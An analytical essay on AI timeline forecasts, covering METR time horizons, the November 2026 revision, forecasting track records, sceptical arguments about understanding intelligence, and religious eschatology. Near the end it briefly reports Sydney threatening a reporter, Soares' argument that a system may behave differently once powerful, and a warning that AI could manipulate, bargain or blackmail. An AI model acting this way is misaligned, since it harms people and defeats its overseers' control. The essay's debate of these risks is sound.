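The growth trend in METR's time horizons is more robust than the estimates for individual models. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with more realistic uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, while a systematic error in the human times could shift a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the horizon doubles every four months, an error of that size would move a projected date by only about five months.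 Even the wide interval for Opus 4.6 affects projected dates less than one might expect. With steady four-month doubling from February 2026, the horizon would reach a working month (about 167 hours) in about 5 months starting from the top of the interval, or 20 months starting from the bottom.

A larger problem is deciding what length of task would count as automating research. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) acknowledged that forecasting from horizons has "huge weaknesses", because it is unclear what horizon would amount to automating software engineering, or whether any finite one would. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) had reported that Kokotajlo was lowering the horizon he required from three years to one, at 80% reliability, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If horizons double every four months,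 that change alone brings the forecast date forward by about six months.

The tasks are also unlike most work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that a program scores them, that they involve no other people or agents, and that few of them penalize mistakes. He also thinks METR timed too few people and drew too many of them from its own circle. ErnestScribbler worries that even the doubling time could be wrong if more skilled people worked on the harder tasks, but he cannot test this without more data from METR.

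Analysts disagree about how much the kind of task matters. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that horizons are about 20 times as long as METR's on software tasks with easily checked results, but only a third to half as long on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* finds a far bigger shortfall on real work. Using the companies' own data, he calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of only about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on METR's chart are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively.

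A 33-fold shortfall is about five doublings. If AI improved as fast on real work as on the benchmark, it would close that gap in twenty months, so Naam's case depends mostly on his other finding, that the length of real tasks AI can do is growing much more slowly.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* makes that finding look less general. From March to October 2026, the estimated success rate of OpenAI's agents rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The October agents did better on the longer tasks than the March agents had done on the shorter ones, so by that standard the length of task they could handle more than doubled in seven months.

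Naam and OpenAI can both be right, because Naam asks for 80% success. An agent that fails half the time is useful when a researcher can easily check its work. A loop without people would need either much greater reliability or very good automatic checks, since ten steps with an 80% chance of success each would all succeed only 11% of the time. OpenAI's averages also include very different results for different kinds of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs and 25% in writing the code that serves its models.

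METR has since changed its tests. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. When it asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful. Anyone extending the chart to fully automated research has to assume that AI will soon acquire the kind of judgement needed for such work.

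### The revision of November 2026

The AI Futures Project moved its forecast to 2027 mainly because of a different METR study. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* summarises the study, an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It based this estimate on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

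Lifland and colleagues use METR's guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so by that estimate AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. Three months earlier, they had put the chance of this happening by November below 4%, even in their most aggressive model. Lifland's own median forecast for the arrival of the superhuman researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027.

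They then estimated the date in several ways. Extending recent trends gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. They also reran their old model, keeping only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate, and got a median of February 2027. These methods overlap, because several of them start from the same few measurements at Anthropic. The old model had also given the present a very low probability, so it may be wrong in some way that the remaining simulated futures share. The team says it could not reach strong conclusions about where the model had failed.

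METR would also not have been surprised by a total acceleration between 1.3 and 3 times. At 1.3, the same arithmetic makes AI's contribution about 1.24. A second post by thezvi, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, so a true value at the bottom of METR's range would be consistent with his forecast.

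Outsiders can't narrow the range, because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. Mother Jones reports that Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, called the evidence proprietary and said it could help competitors. He agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Naam cites two economists, Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think increased spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration.

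The published evidence makes a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a serious possibility, and more likely than it seemed in the summer, but does not show that it is more likely than not. Zvi, who is concerned about AI, puts the chance somewhat below 50% and warns against treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected case.

### Forecasts that came too early

Vinge predicted in a 1993 essay that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years, and that deadline passed in 2023. He also wrote that he would be surprised if such intelligence appeared before 2005 or after 2030, so that forecast may still prove right. Kurzweil predicted human-level AI for 2029 and the singularity for 2045. He has kept both dates for two decades, and neither has arrived.

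*How We're Predicting AI* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, examined 95 predictions of when AI would arrive, going back to 1950. More than a third of the predictors placed AI 15 to 25 years after the time of writing. Experts' dates were much like those of non-experts, and predictions still open in 2012 were much like those that had already failed. These findings are a good reason to distrust a date backed only by the predictor's authority. They apply less to forecasts that extend measured trends, because such forecasts hardly existed before 2012. The usual 15 to 25 years, counted from 2012, also gives 2027 to 2037, so it was too early to know whether the study's most recent predictions would fail.

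*AI 2027* made enough dated claims for people to score it. The project's own assessment, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions*, concluded that the quantities it could measure had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. The newsletter Second Thoughts objected that this figure came mostly from benchmark scores and data-centre construction. The project itself estimated that AI's speed-up of research was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted. A reply pointed out that the AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the prediction.

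After METR's report, the same team calculated that the acceleration was five months ahead of the scenario. The change from 17% of a prediction to well ahead of it within a year could mean that progress sped up, or that nobody measures the speed-up well. The measurement is in doubt because the two estimates used different methods and the second depends heavily on evidence the public can't see.

A missed date does not always count against a forecast. Transformer reported in March 2026 that Ajeya Cotra gave a 10% chance of fully automated AI research by the end of the year. That now looks very unlikely, but her estimate already meant it probably wouldn't happen. Her accuracy can be judged only across many forecasts, by checking whether about a tenth of the things she calls 10% likely happen.

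### Forecasts that came too late

Recent sceptical forecasts have a poor record on benchmarks. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which experts and superforecasters predicted near-term events and long-term risks. In 2025 it checked the questions that had come due, including when AI would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad. The experts' median forecast was 2030 and the superforecasters' was 2035, but AI systems did it in July 2025. Experts had given an 8.6% chance of that happening by 2025, and superforecasters 2.3%.

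Such answers are commonly graded with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect score is 0, the worst is 1, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. On the Olympiad question, the experts' 8.6% scores about 0.84 and the superforecasters' 2.3% about 0.95. Across four AI benchmarks, the superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7% and the experts 24.6%, which suggests the Olympiad miss was not just bad luck.

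That doesn't prove the alarmed side right about the rest of the century. The two groups were about equally accurate across all the questions that had come due, including those about climate and other subjects. People who had forecast the near term well did not give systematically higher or lower estimates of existential risk than the others. But the check does weaken the case for trusting a superforecaster's late date for AI because of a good general record. The institute said in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

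Some forecasters who worry about AI have also underestimated how fast it would improve. In January 2026 Cotra predicted a METR horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would exceed 15 hours. Within two months, Opus 4.6 made her forecasts feel "much too conservative". Her well-known 2020 forecast, which compared the computing power needed for AI with estimates for the brain, was also too conservative. It came close on spending and chip prices, but according to a retrospective quoted in the discussion of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions*, it assumed algorithms would improve by 30% a year, when the actual figure was about 200%.

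Forecasters on both sides made fairly consistent errors. Sceptics underestimated how quickly AI would pass tests, while *AI 2027* overestimated, at least until early 2026, how quickly passing them would speed up real research. METR's November report on Anthropic suggests that the delay between passing tests and speeding up research may be ending. If outsiders could check the report's evidence, it would help settle the argument about dates more than another benchmark record could.

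### A revised forecast or a rescued prophecy

Anyone who keeps changing a predicted date invites comparison with a failed prophet. The usual source for the comparison is *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. They joined a small group around Dorothy Martin, a woman near Chicago who believed that a great flood would come on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers. According to the book, when no flood came, the believers decided that their faith had saved the world, and they began to seek converts after previously avoiding publicity. Festinger explained this as an attempt to reduce cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding a belief that conflicts with the facts. On his account, a failed prediction can strengthen a belief if the believers have given up a great deal for it and support one another.

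The story is much less secure than its fame suggests. In *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (2025), Thomas Kelly used newly opened papers from Festinger's archive to argue that nearly the opposite happened. The group had sought converts well before the date. Afterwards Martin recanted, the recruiting stopped and the group soon broke up. Kelly also found that the researchers had interfered heavily. Riecken posed as a spiritual authority and later admitted that he had "precipitated" the climactic events. People may still sometimes rescue failed prophecies in this way, but the case is no longer proof that they usually do. Critics need direct evidence before they attribute an AI forecaster's revision to dissonance.

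Such evidence would come from what forecasters commit to beforehand. Clark wrote that if no model can build its successor by the end of 2028, this will reveal "some fundamental deficiency" in the present approach, and that people will have to invent something new. He can still explain a miss, but he will have to give up his current view of how AI progresses. A prophet who claims after the date that the catastrophe happened invisibly, or that prayer averted it, doesn't have to change his beliefs.

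Published scoring helps for a similar reason. The AI Futures Project listed its numerical predictions, graded them when the results were unflattering, and published the figures that critics then used against it. Christiano's "reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months is harder to score because the phrase could mean 5% or 60%. If nothing happens by May 2027, that will count much more heavily against a 60% forecast than a 5% one.

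The direction of the revisions matters too. A forecaster who expects next month's evidence to shorten the forecast should shorten it now, so honest revisions should be hard to predict, with some moving the date closer and others moving it away. Always postponing the date as it approaches suggests that the forecaster is protecting a belief. Kokotajlo's median for human-level AI moved from 2027 to 2028 in early 2025 and to the end of 2029 that August, but in 2026 his dates for related milestones moved closer again. He has not always postponed his dates, although moves of two years in each direction also show how little evidence supports any of them.

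Zvi says that Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing rapid internal progress for months, so people who waited for METR to confirm it before changing their minds in November should have done so earlier. This criticism is fair to those who had ignored the companies' statements, but less fair to those who had discounted them because the companies profit from sounding powerful, and who gave more weight to a partly independent investigation.

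The November forecast holds only if nobody slows development substantially. This condition is reasonable, since a pause would delay the event, but it could later serve as an excuse. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their training in 2026, and a forecaster proved wrong in 2027 could blame almost any interruption. People who make or repeat the forecast can prevent this by saying now how long a pause, and at how many companies, would void the forecast.

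## The argument that biological intelligence is not understood

Forecasters who expect automated AI research in 2027 or 2028 extend trends in what machines can do. Many sceptics think no such trend can lead to superintelligence soon, because nobody understands what intelligence is or how it works. Their argument runs:

1. The only general intelligence known to exist is biological.
2. Nobody understands how brains produce it.
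3. People cannot soon build or surpass something they do not understand.
4. A singularity is therefore not near.

Scientific American's *In the Year 9595* argues that we don't know how the brain produces conscious thoughts, "much less how to program a machine to do the same". But an intelligence explosion needs machines that can do AI research, whether or not they are conscious. In *Why we needn't fear the "singularity"*, the biomedical engineer Loeb (2015) attributed the fear to industrialists and philosophers "who don't actually work in neuroscience". His objection matters only if AI has to come from neuroscience, which is the point in dispute.

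### The complexity brake

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who later funded a large brain research institute, made the best-known case with the computer scientist Mark Greaves. Their article "The Singularity Isn't Near" appeared in MIT Technology Review in October 2011, in response to Kurzweil's prediction of a singularity in 2045. They argued that faster chips would not be enough because somebody also has to write smarter software. *Existential risk from AI*, a page of extracts and argument maps, quotes the central premise: "Without having a scientifically deep understanding of cognition, we can't create the software".

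They expected that understanding to come slowly because of what they called the complexity brake. As scientists study a natural system in more depth, they need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories, so each further step takes more effort. This is the familiar problem of diminishing returns to research. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes their main example, which is that the closer researchers look at the brain, the more variation they find among its neurons.

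AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* distinguishes three ways to get the software Allen discusses: developing a detailed science of the brain, duplicating a brain, or building an equivalent from scratch. Allen thought all three unlikely by 2045. He based his view of the third on his impression that AI research had far to go and was not speeding up. AI Impacts replies that such a claim needs measurements, because researchers could have far to go and be progressing slowly but still succeed by a given year.

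Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, complained that Allen had apparently not read his book. He mainly argued that the brain's design must be simpler than the brain looks, because the genome is small. Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) quotes his estimate of the genome's size from an earlier dispute, about 800 million bytes, or 50 million after compression. He also compared the brain to a pancreas. A scientist can model a pancreas by working out what one cell of each type does and repeating it, without simulating every molecule, and Kurzweil thought the cortex repeats one basic module in the same way.

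The genome limits the length of the recipe for a brain, but a short recipe can produce a very complicated result, particularly when the result goes on to learn from the world. Kurzweil and his critic, the biologist PZ Myers, agreed that nobody could work out the brain from the genome alone. Similarly, the program that trains a large language model is much shorter than the genome, yet it produces hundreds of billions of parameters that nobody can read. Allen and Greaves were right that the result can be very hard to understand, but Kurzweil was right that the recipe can be short, and someone who only wants to build an intelligent system needs the recipe rather than an understanding of the result.

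AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* attributes the disagreement to different views of how fast our understanding of biological intelligence grows. Both sides assumed that this understanding had to come first. In 2005 Kurzweil expected effective software models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s, largely from reverse-engineering the brain. His date has held up better than his reason for it. Software that writes essays and programs arrived at about that time, but its developers built it by training on text and code, and took little from neuroscience beyond the original idea of an artificial neural network.

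### What it would mean to understand a brain

The claim that nobody understands the brain is too vague to test until someone defines understanding. It could mean knowing a circuit's wiring (which cells connect to which), its dynamics (how activity changes over time) and its computation (what the circuit works out). Researchers know all three for the fruit fly's compass, a ring of neurons near the centre of its brain. Recordings show a single patch of activity that moves round the ring as the fly turns, and the circuit computes the direction the fly is facing. For most of any brain, researchers know at most one of the three.

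Wiring alone has explained less than many people hoped. In 1986 John White, Sydney Brenner and colleagues published an almost complete wiring diagram of *C. elegans*, a worm a millimetre long with 302 neurons. Forty years later nobody can fully predict the worm's behaviour from it. Randi, Sharma, Dvali and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, switched on neurons one at a time with light and watched which others responded, covering more than 23,000 pairs. The responses differed from the predictions of models based on the wiring. One reason is that the worm's neurons also release chemicals that drift to cells they don't touch, leaving no connection visible under a microscope.

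Larger diagrams have followed quickly. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald et al., 2024) maps a whole fruit-fly brain, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million connections. In 2025 the MICrONS consortium published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, containing about 200,000 cells and 523 million connections. It had also recorded the activity of about 75,000 of the neurons while the mouse watched videos, so researchers can compare wiring and activity in the same tissue.

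Researchers have already used the fly map to predict neural activity in a circuit whose function they knew. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) built a simulation with the real wiring of the fly's motion-vision system. They did not know the properties of the individual cells and connections, so they let a machine-learning program adjust those until the simulation could detect motion. The simulated neurons then behaved much like the real ones in 26 earlier studies. This is progress, but it supports Allen and Greaves, who had said that a bird's anatomy would not be enough to simulate its flight without knowledge of how the parts work together. Lappalainen and colleagues had to specify in advance what the circuit computes, and nobody could do that for most of the human brain.

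In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) asked whether the usual methods of brain research would reveal how a system computes, even with perfect data. They applied these methods to the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I and in early Atari games consoles. They had the complete wiring of its 3,510 transistors and an exact simulation of the chip. They treated running *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall* as the chip's behaviour.

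Jonas and Kording removed each of the chip's transistors in turn, as neuroscientists study damaged brain areas, and found some whose loss stopped only one of the games. None of these transistors was specific to a particular game, though a careless reader might conclude that one was specific to *Donkey Kong*. They also found transistors whose activity followed the brightness of the picture, much as some neurons seem tuned to features of what an animal sees, but this tuning explained nothing about how the chip works. They concluded that the methods revealed interesting structure but missed the organisation that any engineer would describe, with its registers, its arithmetic unit and its cycle of fetching and carrying out instructions.

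The experiment makes the second premise of the sceptics' argument look stronger, since brains are far more complicated than the chip and the data on them are far worse. But a chip is unlike a brain in many ways, so methods that fail on the chip may do better on the brain. The simulated chip also played the games correctly whether or not anyone understood it, which favours the other side. Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, had made the same point about brains, writing that scanning lets people simulate systems they don't understand. He is right in principle, but in practice a simulation needs the behaviour of each part as well as the diagram, and the worm shows how hard that behaviour is to get from living cells.

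| System | Wiring | Dynamics | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | Almost complete | Measured for many pairs of neurons | Clear for some simple behaviours |
| Fruit fly | Complete for one brain | Recorded or simulated for some circuits | Clear for a few circuits, such as the compass |
| Mouse | One cubic millimetre of cortex, and other fragments | Recorded for part of that tissue | Mostly unknown |
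| MOS 6502 chip | Complete | Complete | Known to its designers |
| Large language model | Complete | Complete | Mostly unknown |

The last row matters most for AI. A developer can read every parameter of a language model, record all its activity and rerun it exactly, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain. But the developer still lacks an explanation of the computation.

### Building without understanding

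The weakest part of the sceptics' argument is the assumption that people can't build what they don't understand. Evolution is a blind process, yet it produced human intelligence. In his 2010 paper, Chalmers argued that engineers, who can plan ahead and borrow ideas, should therefore be able to produce human-level AI, and probably much faster than evolution did.

Shulman and Bostrom (2012) point out in *How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?* that evolution's success in producing intelligence on Earth is weak evidence of how hard the task was, because people could not have observed a failure. Even if intelligent life arises on only one planet in a trillion trillion, everyone who asks the question will live on a planet where it arose. They then looked for evidence that avoids this problem. Octopuses and crows evolved considerable intelligence separately from our ancestors, and our existence did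 not depend on their doing so. That suggests the path from simple nervous systems to clever animals is not wildly improbable, though it is weaker evidence about the final step to human abilities.

Evolution also had hundreds of millions of years and an entire planet. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom estimated that even another century of improvement in computer chips at the historical rate would not be enough to simulate the whole process by brute force. So evolution proves that intelligence can arise without anyone understanding it, but not how soon engineers could build it that way.

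Aircraft are the usual example of engineers doing better than nature by another route. An airliner doesn't flap its wings, and nobody needed a theory of feathers to build one. Allen and Greaves were right that a drawing of a bird won't let anyone simulate the bird, but aircraft designers wanted to carry people through the air, which turned out to be much easier. The analogy has limits, however. The Wright brothers watched how birds steer and measured lift on some two hundred model wings in a wind tunnel, so they had some knowledge to work from. They could also tell at once whether a machine flew, whereas people still argue about whether a machine is intelligent.

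Present AI models are closer to the case in dispute, because their makers know how to train them but not how they do what they do. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by researchers at Anthropic, traces some of what happens inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model added 36 and 59, one set of internal signals estimated the rough size of the answer while another determined that the last digit was 5, and the model combined the two. Asked how it had got the answer, it described the standard school method of carrying the one. Nobody had programmed the method it actually used, which appears in no textbook. The paper reports that its techniques gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts tried.

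A far more dramatic example came on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. He released the proof in Lean, a programming language for checking mathematics. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, a small part of Lean, the kernel, tests whether each step follows from basic axioms. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof a day later, after running it through several independent checkers.

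The proof fills about 17 million lines of code, and Alpöge said he was presenting it "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics". Tesla Mag's *« La superintelligence arrive »* (2026) gives the length of a version in ordinary mathematical language as more than 250,000 pages. It also quotes Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who has done much to promote Lean, as saying that for the moment nobody even knows why the theorem is true.

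Nobody can say what happened inside Claude as it found the argument, and nobody yet grasps the argument itself, but Claude still reached a correct result. This is a direct counterexample to the idea that people must understand an intellectual achievement before a machine they built can produce it.

Claude had human help, though. In the announcement quoted in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge says that he had found the line of attack, which combined two ideas from a simpler setting, and guided Claude to the right version of the problem before Claude "far outpaced" him.

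### What the sceptics can still say

A sceptic can accept the proof and still deny that it is strong evidence of general intelligence. Mathematics in Lean is unusually well suited to AI because a program can tell for certain whether an attempt has succeeded, so a system can make an enormous number of attempts and keep those that pass. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* raises the possibility that AI will solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

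Kevin Kelly, the technology writer behind The Technium, gives a general reason to expect such uneven results. He argues that intelligence is a mixture of many kinds of thinking, so animals and machines can't be ranked on a single scale. If he is right, a great advance in one kind need not bring advances in the others. But it would then be odd to require AI to match people at everything before calling it dangerous or transformative, since a system that was excellent at AI research and hopeless in social settings could still start an intelligence explosion.

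The generality objection therefore depends on whether AI research resembles a Lean proof. Some parts do, such as making a program run faster, because a computer can measure success, but others, such as choosing a direction or judging an ambiguous experiment, do not. The difference can be large. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* (2026) reports that on 6 October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a result that the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating had never expected to see in his lifetime. Yet OpenAI estimated that its agents still failed most half-day research tasks that month.

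Brains also do much more than AI models with far less data and energy. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by age thirteen. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models (2025) on about 36 trillion tokens, or fragments of words, which is more than 200,000 times as much language. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it uses roughly 3.5 megawatt-hours in twenty years. By Meta's published figures, the processors that trained the largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024 could have used about 21,600 megawatt-hours, some six thousand times as much.

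These comparisons need care because a child starts with a brain shaped by evolution and learns from sight, touch and movement as well as words, and because a company can copy a trained model, whereas every child has to learn from scratch. Still, a difference this large is good evidence that brains learn in some way that engineers have not found. The difference would matter most in fields where data are scarce and tests are slow. Yet people who expect an intelligence explosion cite the same gap as support. Davidson and Houlden counted the gap between AI training and a human lifetime of learning as room for improvement, and an automated researcher that discovered the brain's method could close it quickly. Although the gap shows that present systems are wasteful, it cannot show that they will stay that way.

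### A proof that learning cannot get there

Some critics have tried to replace the appeal to ignorance with a theorem. Van Rooij, Guest, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, claim to prove that nobody can feasibly build human-like cognition by learning from data. They imagine an engineer with ideal conditions, who can draw as many examples of human behaviour as she likes and use any learning method. Her task is to find a program A, no longer than some fixed length, that behaves appropriately slightly more often than chance. If B is the set of possible behaviours and B_s the set of appropriate ones in situation s, she needs

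Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε

where the fraction is the chance of acting appropriately at random and ε is a small margin.

The proof connects this task to one that computer scientists already consider hopeless. Suppose someone supplies a stream of examples and guarantees that either a short program predicts them perfectly or no short program beats chance. Deciding which is true is intractable, meaning that the work needed grows explosively with the size of the problem, unless a conjecture accepted by nearly all specialists is false. If the engineer had a fast learning method, she could run it on the examples and test its answer on new ones. If the answer beat chance, she would know that a perfect program existed, and if it didn't, she would know that none did. She would have solved the intractable problem quickly, so no such method can exist if the conjecture is true.

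Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, objected in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024) that the proof depends on an unjustified assumption about where the examples come from. The problem is hopeless because the examples may come from any source, including one with no detectable pattern, such as a good secret code, but human behaviour is one particular source with a great deal of structure. He argues that anyone repairing the proof would have to define "human-like" precisely enough to show that learning human-like behaviour is as hard as the worst cases. They would also have to allow for inductive bias, the tendency of any real learning system to pick up some patterns more easily than others.

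His objection seems to refute the strong conclusion. If the proof needed no facts about human behaviour, it would also show that machines can't learn to read handwriting, which they did decades ago. The weaker result, that no method can learn every possible behaviour efficiently, is still true. Van Rooij and colleagues also warn cognitive scientists against treating a system as a theory of the mind just because it imitates one, which doesn't depend on the theorem.

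Landgrebe and Smith go further in their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, arguing that machines with close to human linguistic and social skills are mathematically impossible. They reason that the mind belongs to a class of complex systems that no equations can model well enough. Even if they are right about the mind, a machine can hold a conversation without containing a model of a human brain, just as an aircraft can fly without containing a model of a bird. Fluent chatbots already cast doubt on the part of their claim about language.

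### Ignorance as a reason for fear

Yudkowsky and Soares agree with the sceptics that nobody understands how these minds work, but draw the opposite conclusion. In *Nate Soares on Why AI Could Kill Us All*, an interview with Mounk, Soares says that AI is grown rather than built. When ordinary software misbehaves, a programmer can usually find the faulty line and correct it. When a chatbot threatens a reporter, as Microsoft's Sydney did in 2023, its makers have no such line to find. They know how they trained it, but not why it can talk or why it makes threats.

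The sceptic argues that machine intelligence won't arrive because we don't understand intelligence, while Soares argues that the same ignorance guarantees it will arrive before anyone can control it. Only one of these inferences can be right about any particular system. The history of language models favours Soares on arrival, because people built them without first understanding language.

Ignorance of how intelligence works is not enough to show that AI is dangerous. Doctors used general anaesthetics for well over a century without knowing how they work, and patients were right to accept them because a long record showed their effects. Ignorance of a mechanism is tolerable when people can test the result thoroughly and recover from a failure. Soares's argument therefore also depends on his claims that a dangerous system may behave differently once it has power, and that people may not recover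 from the first serious failure.

The Riemann proof shows what testing can and cannot establish. Mathematicians can rely on an argument that nobody understands, from a machine that nobody understands, because Lean's kernel is small enough for people to inspect and checks every argument the same way, whatever its source. No equivalent program can check whether an AI system will still do what its makers want when it runs a laboratory or a power grid. Interpretability research, the study of what happens inside models, may one day provide such a check, but insight into a quarter of the prompts falls far short of one.

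People inside the industry have begun to speak in the same terms. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki called his September 2026 essay "An Alien Mind". Mint's *OpenAI chief scientist warns future AI could manipulate, bargain with or blackmail* quotes him as saying that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He also hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become more common. He uses the argument in a measured way, because he names what people don't know how to do and recommends going more slowly until they do.

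Alexandr Wang, who runs Meta's Superintelligence Labs, used the phrase more freely. Two days after the Riemann announcement, he wrote on X that superintelligence was coming. Business Today's *'Superintelligence is...'* quotes his description of the proof as "completed with the help of an alien mind that we don't understand". He argued that AI research takes less intellect than the Riemann hypothesis, so a system able to help with the hypothesis can automate the research. He also argued that people could hardly keep control of self-improvement without limits. A day later, according to ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026), he added that this path is not inevitable and praised Meta's own record on safety.

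"We don't understand" is accurate, but "alien" is doubtful, since Claude learned from human writing and Alpöge describes the argument as a descendant of one by the mathematician Sergei Stepanov. Researchers who took apart OpenAI's earlier quasi-Riemann proof found many familiar ideas in it, though Keating's first impression was that the new proof is completely different. Wang's inference from difficulty is weaker still. AI often fails at tasks for reasons other than the intellect they demand, as when agents failed ordinary half-day research tasks in October. Wang acknowledges part of this when he lists the remaining obstacles as know-how, "plumbing" and experimentation, which are the things that take time.

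### Where the argument still holds

Brain emulation, the project of copying a particular brain into a computer, depends on knowledge that neuroscientists lack. The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, more than 600,000 times as many as the fly's, and nobody has produced a complete and faithful emulation of even the worm's 302. IEEE Spectrum's *The Consciousness Conundrum* describes the hopeful view that the brain is a computer with a messy wiring diagram. The lack of a faithful worm emulation suggests that even a clean diagram leaves most of the work undone. Anyone who expects to upload a mind by the 2040s, or to merge with machines as Kurzweil does, has to explain how researchers will measure the dynamics of a living human brain by then. The complexity brake is a serious objection to these expectations, though better AI could also speed up the measuring and modelling.

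The argument is much weaker against AI built by training, which doesn't have to wait for neuroscience, but it still gives some reason to doubt confident dates. Without a theory of what makes a problem hard for a machine, forecasters have to guess from past results how long a solution will take, and their guesses for the Riemann hypothesis were far too late. Thezvi reports that the Metaculus forecast was 2035 a week before the announcement and had been in the 2040s in July. Many users don't keep their forecasts up to date, so the crowd may have expected a proof somewhat sooner. Thirty-five days before the proof, Terence Tao, one of the most respected living mathematicians, suggested "maybe 2050". Claude itself, asked about a period of forty days, gave a probability of 0.05%.

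Allen and Greaves rightly wrote that "Truly significant conceptual breakthroughs don't arrive when predicted", but they took this as a reason to expect the singularity a very long time from now. A breakthrough that nobody can predict may come decades later than expected or, as in November, decades earlier. People who don't understand intelligence are in no position to promise either that superintelligence will arrive by 2027 or that it is far away.

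## Eschatology, apocalypse and their secular forms

People set dates for the end of the world long before computers existed, and scholars of religion have terms for the different ways of expecting it. Critics who call the singularity a religion often use these terms loosely. Exact definitions make it possible to check how closely an AI forecast resembles a prophecy, and the resemblance varies a good deal between forecasts.

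### The terms

Eschatology is doctrine about the end of history, and a believer may expect the last judgement only in some remote age. Apocalypticism is the belief that the present order will soon end in a decisive upheaval, usually followed by a transformed world. Millennialism, also called millenarianism, is the expectation of a collective, earthly and imminent salvation. Its name comes from the thousand-year reign of Christ in the Book of Revelation. The St Andrews Encyclopaedia of Theology treats millenarianism as a kind of apocalypticism, and apocalypticism as a part of eschatology.

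The historian Norman Cohn set five conditions for millennialism. Salvation must come to the faithful as a group, on this earth, soon and suddenly, through supernatural powers, and so completely that life becomes perfect. Wessinger (2024), in *Why Study Millennialism Today?*, relaxes several of these conditions because real movements often don't meet them. Her definition still requires an imminent collective salvation that removes "the unpleasant limitations of the human condition", but it can happen in heaven. The agent that brings it about must be superhuman but need not be supernatural, and may have human helpers. According to *Millenarianism, Millennialism, Chiliasm, and Millenarism* (2021), an entry in CenSAMM's dictionary of apocalyptic movements, her definition covers groups that wait for extraterrestrials to change the world.

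Any salvation through AI would take place in this universe, so the question of heaven makes little difference here. Who or what would bring about that salvation matters more. A superintelligence would be literally superhuman, but an engineer who expects to build one is not following its plan.

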